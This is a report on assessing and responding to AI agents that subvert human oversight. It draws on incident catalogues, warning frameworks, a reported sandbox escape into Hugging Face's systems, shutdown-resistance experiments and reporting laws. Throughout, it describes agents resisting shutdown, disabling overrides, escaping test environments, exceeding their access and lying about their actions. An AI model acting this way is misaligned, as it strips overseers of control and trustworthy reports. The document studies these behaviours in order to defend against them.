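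Good behaviour is evidence too, though it may be weak. In this example, 40% of subverting agents and 80% of the others would wait for approval, so seeing an agent wait lowers the probability that it is a subverting agent only from 1% to 0.5%.

### Signs that share a cause

An assessor who finds several signs can multiply their ratios together only if the signs are independent. This means that once we know whether the agent is subverting oversight, seeing one sign makes the others no more or less likely.

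Suppose the bookkeeper got no alert about a payment, the log entry was a day late, and the weekly summary left the payment out. If each sign is five times as likely from an agent that is subverting oversight as from one that isn't, multiplying the three ratios gives 125, which raises a 1% suspicion to 56%. But the same notification program produces the alerts, the log and the summary. A crash in that program would explain all three signs, so together they count as one sign with a ratio of 5 and should raise the suspicion to about 5%.

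To avoid this mistake, the assessor can consider the signs one at a time and ask how likely each is, given those already found. After a missing alert, a late log entry is likely whether the agent or the program is at fault, so it adds little. A false statement that the alert went out would add more, because a crash doesn't explain it as easily. The worked example uses one ratio for disabling the override and lying about it because the two acts aren't independent, since an agent that has disabled an override has more to lie about.

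### Counting incidents on X

To replace the illustrative figures with real ones, an assessor would need to know how often agents do these things in ordinary use. The largest collection of cases comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, an AISI-funded project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the observatory works and defines scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its users or developers didn't intend. The paper also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned without being covert, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

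Their first study covered posts on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained words about scheming or expressed shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept doubtful ones, which left 183,420.
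3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Of these 698 incidents, 516 only just qualified, with a score of 5. That score means scheming or related behaviour was the more likely explanation, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were doubts about credibility. Only one incident, in which an OpenClaw agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer after he rejected its code, scored 8, and none scored 9.

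The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while two human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70. This is good agreement, but the researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, whereas only about 1 post in 200 qualified in the full set. If Claude wrongly passed 1 post in 400, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts can't rule out an error rate that low.

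Some cases directly involve overseers' power to overrule an AI system. In one, Claude wrote itself an approval to publish a website, acted on it, and then claimed the user had sent it. In another, an agent kept posting to a chat service after its operator revoked its access. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a later, smaller case. An Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent got him a place in a popular class by removing someone else from the waiting list without his knowledge. It apologised but couldn't restore the other person's position.

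In most cases the harm was limited or easy to repair. Where it was severe, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found it hard to attribute to scheming. For example, Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' submissions, which an agent could also do because it misunderstood an instruction.

### What period does each total cover?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the study's first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold, so more general talk about misbehaving AI doesn't explain the whole rise. But OpenClaw and several new models built for agent work came out during those months, so people were probably giving agents far more to do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the increase.

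Later figures come from news reports about the observatory. The most detailed is DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a Chinese news brief that an AI model generated automatically. It gives 158 incidents for June 2026 and 306 for July. Converting all the counts to daily averages makes them easier to compare:

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
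| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | about 339 | 11.3 |

July's count was almost double June's, as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) stresses, but June was much quieter than February and March, and July only returned to their level. The 30 days to 7 August set a record, about 13% above that level. The increase since March is therefore much smaller than the comparison with June suggests, assuming the observatory hasn't changed how it counts.

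OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) also gives a figure of over 300 for July. All three reports of this number repeat the observatory's own count, so they are another case of signs that share a cause, and together they are no better evidence than one report.

They also disagree about the total. Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 alone, while DoNews gives 1,664 as the cumulative total up to 9 August. The cumulative reading fits the other figures well. If the count began in October 2025, 698 incidents had occurred by 12 March. Subtracting those, the June and July counts, and roughly 100 for early August from 1,664 leaves about 400 for the 80 days between mid-March and the end of May. That is 5 a day, close to the average for June. This match doesn't prove that the total starts in October, but 1,664 needs checking before anyone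 quotes it as a figure for 2026.

### Why these posts don't give a rate

A rate needs a denominator, which here would be the number of times AI systems could have misbehaved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say plainly that they don't have one. The number of incidents they find depends on four things:

*incidents found = tasks given to AI × chance of an incident × chance that somebody notices and posts it × chance that the filters keep it*

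Suppose agents carried out 100 million tasks in July. If users posted 1 incident in 10, the 306 incidents found would represent about 3,000 in total, or 1 in every 33,000 tasks. If they posted only 1 in 10,000, there would have been about 3 million incidents, or 1 in every 33 tasks. The count is the same in both cases. (These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that the filters miss nothing.)

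The people who post aren't a random sample of users either. According to Eastern Eye, most incidents recorded in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work. A developer who sees an agent delete a database may post a screenshot, while an accountant may have to keep quiet because the records are confidential. The chance of posting can also change quickly. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion in mid-July, and the coverage may have led people to report behaviour they would have ignored in June.

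Somebody has to notice a deception before it can be catalogued, so the most successful deceptions are the least likely to appear. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue, has the same limitation. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. In none of them did an agent take effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence from its logs. This is mildly reassuring, but such cases would be hard to detect and might be missing from the catalogue.

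AuthorizationBench reports an overreach rate of 19.2%, but on tasks its researchers designed to tempt agents. For real tasks, we have only a count of cases and don't know the total number of tasks, so we can't calculate a rate. Neither figure gives the probability that an ordinary invoice agent will disable an override.

The observatory's work is still useful. Several hundred reports from ordinary users now make it much harder to believe that models misbehave only in scenarios researchers have invented. The count might also reveal a sudden change that deserves investigation. *Signals in the Noise* supports this use of public evidence but finds that people relying on it alone couldn't spot a loss of control as it happens or be very sure that one had occurred. Internal logs and other records that would tell them more are often held by the companies that build and run the systems, so an assessor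 inside one of those companies may have better evidence about a single agent than the public has about all agents.

### Seven indicators

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a way to organise the signs without estimating a rate. Their framework of February 2026 borrows from Cold War intelligence work, in which analysts decided beforehand which developments, such as a build-up of military equipment, might precede an attack. For AI, they propose seven indicators:

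| Indicator | What it might look like in the accounts office |
|---|---|
| Scheming | The agent follows the payment rules during an audit and secretly ignores them afterwards |
| Manipulation | It sends doubtful payments to the manager who is easiest to persuade |
| Deception | It logs a duplicate invoice as a new one |
| Self-preserving behaviour | It disables the cancel button, or hides a mistake so that nobody will correct it |
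| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It gives itself access to a second bank account |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It has learned to empty the invoice queue, so it pays bills that nobody owes |
| Model and behaviour drift | It follows the safety rules less closely after months of updates and user feedback |

Blocking an override falls mainly under self-preserving behaviour, which includes avoiding correction, shutdown or replacement. If the agent also lies about it, the deception category applies too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put Palisade's shutdown experiments in the self-preserving category.

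The term "self-preserving behaviour" can mislead, because a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task meets the definition without having any general tendency to preserve itself. An assessor should use the term to record what the model did, without assuming why.

All seven indicators also describe things that an AI does. If the bookkeeper has stopped reading her alerts, or the company chose a bank that never recalls payments, no indicator applies. The framework could therefore assign its lowest level to a well-behaved agent that nobody can stop.

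### The warning levels

The framework also has six levels, which describe how serious the evidence has become for AI systems in general. This table shortens the criteria:

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
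| 3, high | Incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system or context, or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
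| 5, emergency | Fundamentally compromised controls, corrections that don't work, and harm on a large scale |

In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level the world had reached. Their organisation, IST, first applied the scale to particular incidents on 6 August, after AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems that summer.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent in its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing both models on an internal security challenge called ExploitGym. According to IST, the models broke out of their isolated test environment while trying to solve the challenge and reached Hugging Face's production database.

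Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. If an overseer needed 4 minutes to decide and intervene, as the bookkeeper does, the agents would have taken about 11 more actions in that time.

OpenAI reported that earlier models had run into the same obstacle in the test environment and given up. The newer models' success could reflect greater skill, greater persistence or both. It need not reflect a new aim, because breaking in served the task OpenAI had set. In a related case, another OpenAI model spent about an hour getting around its restrictions to publish its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to post them only in an internal chat.

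An agent that is too eager to finish its task might well do all of this, and so might one with a standing tendency to escape control. The intrusion, though very serious, is therefore only modest evidence for one explanation over the other. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that the models would reliably respect the limits of a test.

### Was Level 2 the right rating?

IST grouped the Hugging Face intrusion with the incidents that Anthropic and AISI had found in their own security tests, and rated them all Level 2. It did so because the behaviour had moved from test environments to production systems, and because all the cases pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

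This rating is hard to reconcile with the framework's criteria. IST found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, and the framework lists two indicators in the same system or context under Level 3. IST found three in AISI's case, where an agent invented identities to get its code approved: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The framework lists three indicators in a single case under Level 4, together with strategic concealment, and the agent had also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

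AISI's case could be rated below Level 4, because the Level 4 wording lists widespread incidents, three indicators, concealment and measurable harm in one line without making clear whether a case must meet all of them. If it must, AISI's case falls short, since the incidents weren't widespread and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The case still meets the criterion for Level 3, which doesn't depend on any other condition.

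The incidents began in tests, but that isn't a good reason to lower the rating to Level 1, which covers behaviour that appears only in controlled evaluations. The agents reached databases and computers owned by people outside the tests, so these evaluations weren't controlled in the way Level 1 assumes. IST overstates the case when it writes that the behaviour appeared in deployment, because the agents were in tests and only the systems they affected were in ordinary use.

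Level 3 fits the written criteria best, and the observatory's evidence also supports it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found numerous coding agents that tried to put code into live systems after their users had forbidden it, which looks like a consistent pattern across real deployments. Level 2 is more defensible as an overall judgement that the incidents were few and people stopped them, but that judgement would not be based on the written criteria.

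Counting indicators also repeats the mistake of treating signs that share a cause as independent evidence. In AISI's case, the same invented identities count as both deception and manipulation. If the framework had a single category for both, the case would be just as serious but would have one fewer indicator and might get a lower level. A level is therefore a convenient warning for policymakers but a poor substitute for a likelihood ratio. An assessor learns more by recording where the incident happened, what the agent did, whether it concealed anything and who was harmed.

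### From maths problems to catastrophe

Even a well-documented case of resistance may reveal little about what the same model would do when much more is at stake. In Palisade's shutdown experiments, the models were working on maths problems, and nothing suggested that finishing them would be dangerous. Thorstad argues that the experiments therefore don't show that a model would resist if carrying on meant a catastrophe, because a model that cares about people has a strong reason to stop in that case and almost none when only arithmetic is at stake.

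His point can be put as a likelihood ratio. Suppose 90% of models that would resist shutdown even in a catastrophe would also resist it during a maths test, and 60% of models that would stop in a catastrophe would resist it during the test too. The ratio is then only 1.5, so seeing a model resist during the test raises the probability that it would resist in a catastrophe from 1% to about 1.5%. These numbers are again illustrative, but the argument holds whenever resistance during the test is common among both kinds of model.

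The strongest reply is that an agent can cause a catastrophe without knowing it. Overseers most need a stop command when they know something the agent doesn't. An agent that stops only when it can see the danger will carry on in those cases, even if it has no hostile aim. For example, the invoice agent might be about to send the company's last £54,000 to a fraudster, but see only a routine payment and a routine order from the bookkeeper to stop.

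Agents can also misjudge the stakes. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after convincing itself that they were simulated. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that the harm an agent does depends on both its tendencies and what people entrust to it. An agent that sometimes ignores instructions could do much more harm in a power station than in a test folder, even if its tendencies stay the same.

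Thorstad's point that a request to stop is itself a warning answers part of this. But it describes how a well-designed AI would respond, and some of the models in the experiments carried on after being explicitly told to allow a shutdown. Better instructions fixed much of the problem, which supports his view that the models had no fixed determination to survive, but that doesn't help an overseer who discovers during an emergency that the instructions were unclear.

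Thorstad is therefore right that these experiments are weak evidence that AI systems would knowingly cause a catastrophe to avoid shutdown, and his critics are right that the same experiments are good evidence that a stop command can fail. These are different claims, so the same result can have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the first and a large one for the second.

### Evidence about aims and evidence about control

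The same distinction applies to the bookkeeper. If she presses "cancel" while the bank still lists a payment as pending and the money goes anyway, she learns very little about the agent's goals. The harness may have lost her command, or the agent may have prioritized finishing the task. Her suspicion that the agent is subverting oversight might rise only from 1% to 3%. But whatever the agent's motives, she has seen that she couldn't overrule that payment.

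The Hugging Face intrusion also gives both kinds of evidence. People still dispute why the agents acted as they did, but the evidence about the controls is much less open to dispute. IST reports that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of the summer's three cases.

Evidence about control is also easier to collect. The bookkeeper can't observe the agent's aims directly, but she can send 20 small test payments and try to cancel each one. If any cancellation fails, she has found a fault. If all 20 work, she can be fairly confident that the button fails less than about 14% of the time, because a higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such sets of 20. She would need about 300 successful cancellations to lower that limit to 1%.

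She can't learn from those tests whether the agent would disable the button later, in a situation she hasn't tried. In the worked example, by contrast, an agent that has already disabled an override and lied about it might have a 50% chance of being innocent, but the override is gone either way.

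## Restore the power to overrule, and report what happened

Suppose the invoice agent has disabled the cancel button and told the bookkeeper that the button works. Nobody knows yet whether the agent mistook the button for a fault or was trying to keep her from using it. The company should restore her ability to cancel payments before it investigates why the agent disabled the button.

### Why the repair comes first

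Say the investigation will take ten working days, and the agent makes 40 payments a day, of which 1 in 100 is a £1,800 mistake. If the agent keeps running without an override, the company can expect four mistakes, a loss of £7,200. If repairing the override would let the bookkeeper stop nine in ten of these mistakes, the repair would save £6,480. This estimate assumes that the agent is only faulty. If it is working against her, it could do much more damage, so the repair is worth making whatever the investigation finds.

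A repair that works for a confused agent might fail with one that is avoiding control. The company can address this by putting the override where the agent can't alter it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends building shutdown and override controls as system privileges, outside the agent's own reasoning. In the accounts office, this could be a payment limit that the bank enforces and only the owner's login can change.

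The agent's motives matter later, when the company decides how much authority to give back.

### The order of action

The company should halt the agent or limit what it can do, save the records, and undo what it still can. It should then restore and test its overseers' power to overrule the agent before returning the agent's authority in stages.

Stopping further permanent effects may not require switching the agent off. If the company takes away the agent's power to send money, the agent can still match invoices to orders. Casper and Mindermann describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by slowing an agent's use of its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts it down for good. The bookkeeper should block payments at the bank rather than by messaging the agent, because Summer Yue's messages didn't stop her agent. The bookkeeper also needs to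 cancel any payments the agent has already scheduled.

Shutting an agent down can destroy evidence. Tencent Cloud's software for running agents, for example, clears an agent's memory when a session ends. This is a sensible protection in ordinary use, but after an incident it could erase the text the model was working from, which the company needs for testing a copy. Once payments have stopped, the company should pause the agent and copy its messages, settings and files before ending the session. If money is still leaving the account and nothing else will stop it, the company should shut the agent down even if that erases its memory.

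The bookkeeper should then reverse mistakes in order of deadline, not size. Suppose she can recall a £9,000 payment until tomorrow and a £400 payment for another 6 minutes, and each recall takes her 4 minutes. If she starts with the £9,000, she will have only 2 minutes left for the £400 and will lose it. She can recover both if she starts with the £400. Casper and Mindermann assign responsibility for reversing the agent's effects to whoever controls its working environment, which may be the company using it, the platform provider or both. The company and the provider should agree beforehand who will call the bank.

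The bookkeeper can test the new override with trial payments, as in the previous section, but she should do it under the conditions in which the old one failed. If the agent ignored her partway through a batch, stopping it while it is idle proves little. She should also confirm each cancellation with the bank, because the agent has given her a false report about the button before.

Finally, the company can give authority back in stages, as Utah did with its prescribing AI. Casper and Mindermann recommend relaxing approval requirements only when an agent has shown it is reliable. But a clean record during the approval stage shows that the agent proposes sensible payments while somebody is checking them. It is weaker evidence of what the agent will do afterwards, so the company should keep checking a random sample of payments and decide in advance what would make it go back a stage.

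### Match the response to the finding

The first steps are much the same for every incident, but the lasting remedy depends on what the assessor found.

| Finding | What to change | What probably won't help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did what its settings allowed | Add a holding period or lower the spending limit | Replacing the model |
| It overreached by mistake | Write down the missing limit and enforce it in the harness or at the bank | Asking the agent to be more careful |
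| Its overseers had stopped checking | Cut the number of alerts and give them time and practice | Adding another approval step |
| It subverted oversight | Keep it away from live systems, recheck its earlier notices and tell the model's developer | Accepting its promise not to do it again |

An incident can need more than one of these remedies. A bookkeeper who ignores her alerts may be supervising an agent that also exceeds its limits, and fixing one problem would not fix the other.

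Subversion is the hardest finding to respond to. Casper and Mindermann say that their recommended controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as engineered. Passing the usual checks is therefore not enough reason to put such an agent back to work. The company may have to replace the model. Other companies using the same model may have the same problem, so its developer needs to know.

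### The cost of caution

After a bad payment, an owner may want a person to approve every payment. At 4 minutes each, approving 40 payments a day would take the bookkeeper 2 hours and 40 minutes. She would probably start approving them without reading them, and then nobody would be overseeing the agent's payments.

Companies should set the delay separately for each kind of action. If suppliers allow 30 days for payment, holding each payment for an hour does the company almost no harm and gives the bookkeeper time to step in. But a bank's fraud filter would be useless if it waited an hour.

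Another way to reduce requests is to let people write standing rules, such as "never delete anything". In theory, they decide once, when they have time to think, and the software applies the decision from then on. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software.

Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the agent's tasks, such as booking an airport ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants in one group approved or refused each action individually. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Each person in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending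 money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Average requests per person | Average time spent | Overreach that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40% |
| A model, which referred doubtful actions to the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46% |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules | 60% |

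The people who wrote their own rules let through the most overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than the people who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time. Participants in all three groups completed most of the necessary actions.

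The rules failed mainly because they left so much undecided. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreach actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule. In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to people, so every one that went ahead there also had a person's approval.

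An action the user approved may not be overreach, because approval brings it within the authorised scope as the term is used here. Some participants may have liked the agent's ideas, and between 84% and 100% of those asked in each group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The 60% is therefore a poor measure of harm. A better reason for concern is that participants often approved things they had earlier said the agent should never do, in 24 of the 56 cases where Yan could compare the two answers.

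The study has other limits. Nobody's real money or messages were at risk, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. Leaving those people out gave a similar result, with a gap of 25 points instead of 20.1. The experiment also compared complete designs, so it can't show that writing rules made people more willing to approve.

The bookkeeper's employer can still learn from it. The "ask" setting only postpones the decision to a moment when the bookkeeper may be busy. The company should use "never" for anything the agent has no reason to do, such as changing a supplier's bank details, and have the bank or harness enforce it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which would let the bookkeeper veto an action without having to answer every time.

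### The right to override in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal right to overrule an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers "disregard, override or reverse the output", decide not to use the system, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to monitor the system properly and stay aware of automation bias.

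These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't set a minimum time for people to intervene. Someone reading the rule carelessly could accept a stop button that the bookkeeper can reach only after a payment is final, but that button would hardly meet the separate requirement that people can oversee the system effectively.

The duties aren't in force yet. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Many agents will also fall outside them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that whether they are high-risk depends mainly on what they are for. An agent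 that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that pays invoices probably wouldn't.

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate, voluntary code, whose safety chapter applies only to models that carry systemic risk. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, lists loss of human control over AI among the four systemic risks named in the code. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says the chapter covers risk assessment and incident reporting, among other things. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that developers who sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. They must also report incidents by set deadlines, including when they reasonably suspect that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. But another law firm, Latham & Watkins, points out that the code doesn't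 settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives developers some leeway.

### What counts as a reportable incident in the United States

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It appears in California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both laws concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An incident qualifies in any of four ways:

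1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The laws define such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One of these kinds is a model evading the control of its developer or user.
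3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

Neither law defines loss of control. In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and its fines for large developers can reach $1 million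 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill numbered S. 2938, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" far more broadly. Its definition includes an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope, or subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The bill hasn't become law. WTFVote's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's referral to a committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action.

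### One case under five texts

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a frontier model and the company operates wherever each text in the table applies. The agent pays a duplicate invoice before anyone can object, disables the cancel button and tells the bookkeeper that the button works. Nobody is injured and the company loses £1,800.

| Text | Does the case trigger it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not, even after the new dates | Paying invoices is unlikely to count as a high-risk use |
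| EU code of practice | Probably not | It binds only developers who sign it, and the harm is small |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody was hurt, and the agent deceived a customer, not its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, even after it takes effect | It uses the same definition as California |
| S. 2938 | Yes, if it became law | The agent subverted an oversight mechanism and deceived its operator |

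The only text that clearly covers this case is a bill that hasn't become law, and it would cover too much. An agent that pays an invoice twice by mistake has also behaved contrary to its instructions, so the bill would put that mistake in the same category as disabling the button. The bill also wouldn't require the company to report anything. It would mainly require developers of advanced systems to take part in a government testing programme.

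The state definitions have the opposite weakness. They leave out most early signs of lost control, because three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm and the fourth covers only deception of the developer. It is unclear whether the fourth kind includes the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's models got past the company's controls during a test of security skills, which may not count as a test designed to elicit deception. But a lawyer could dispute whether breaking out of a test environment is a "deceptive technique" and whether it demonstrated enough catastrophic risk.

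The bookkeeper's company should report the incident even if none of these laws requires it. The owner, the software supplier and the model's developer can each fix something that the others can't, and anyone whose bank details the agent exposed needs to know. California's reporting form is a reasonable starting point. The form must include the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The company should add what it had authorised, when each event happened, whether anyone could have intervened, and whether the override now works. It should keep these facts separate from its theory of why the agent acted as it did, so that it can revise the theory without casting doubt on the facts.

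### How developers treat the sign

Anthropic acted before it had settled on an explanation for the July incidents. The International Bar Association's news article *Artificial intelligence* reports that the company paused training in late July. Anthropic also built a tool that scans a model's actions as it works and blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. It didn't revise its account of why the models had behaved that way until September. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by promising better-isolated test environments and stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's lifecycle.

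In September 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out how it manages severe risks, to cover misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The framework is wider than the state reporting rules because it applies before anyone has been hurt, but the company can change it.

### What outsiders can check

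California's law makes such frameworks easier to check. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must generally describe and justify what they remove.

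The public will learn much less about individual incidents. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised, combined information. These annual reports begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Members of the public can also submit reports. California's emergency services office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

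A supplier worried about the invoice agent can run a further check without access to the model. It can ask the company to start a small payment while the agent is busy, have the bookkeeper cancel it, and then compare the bank's record with the agent's log.
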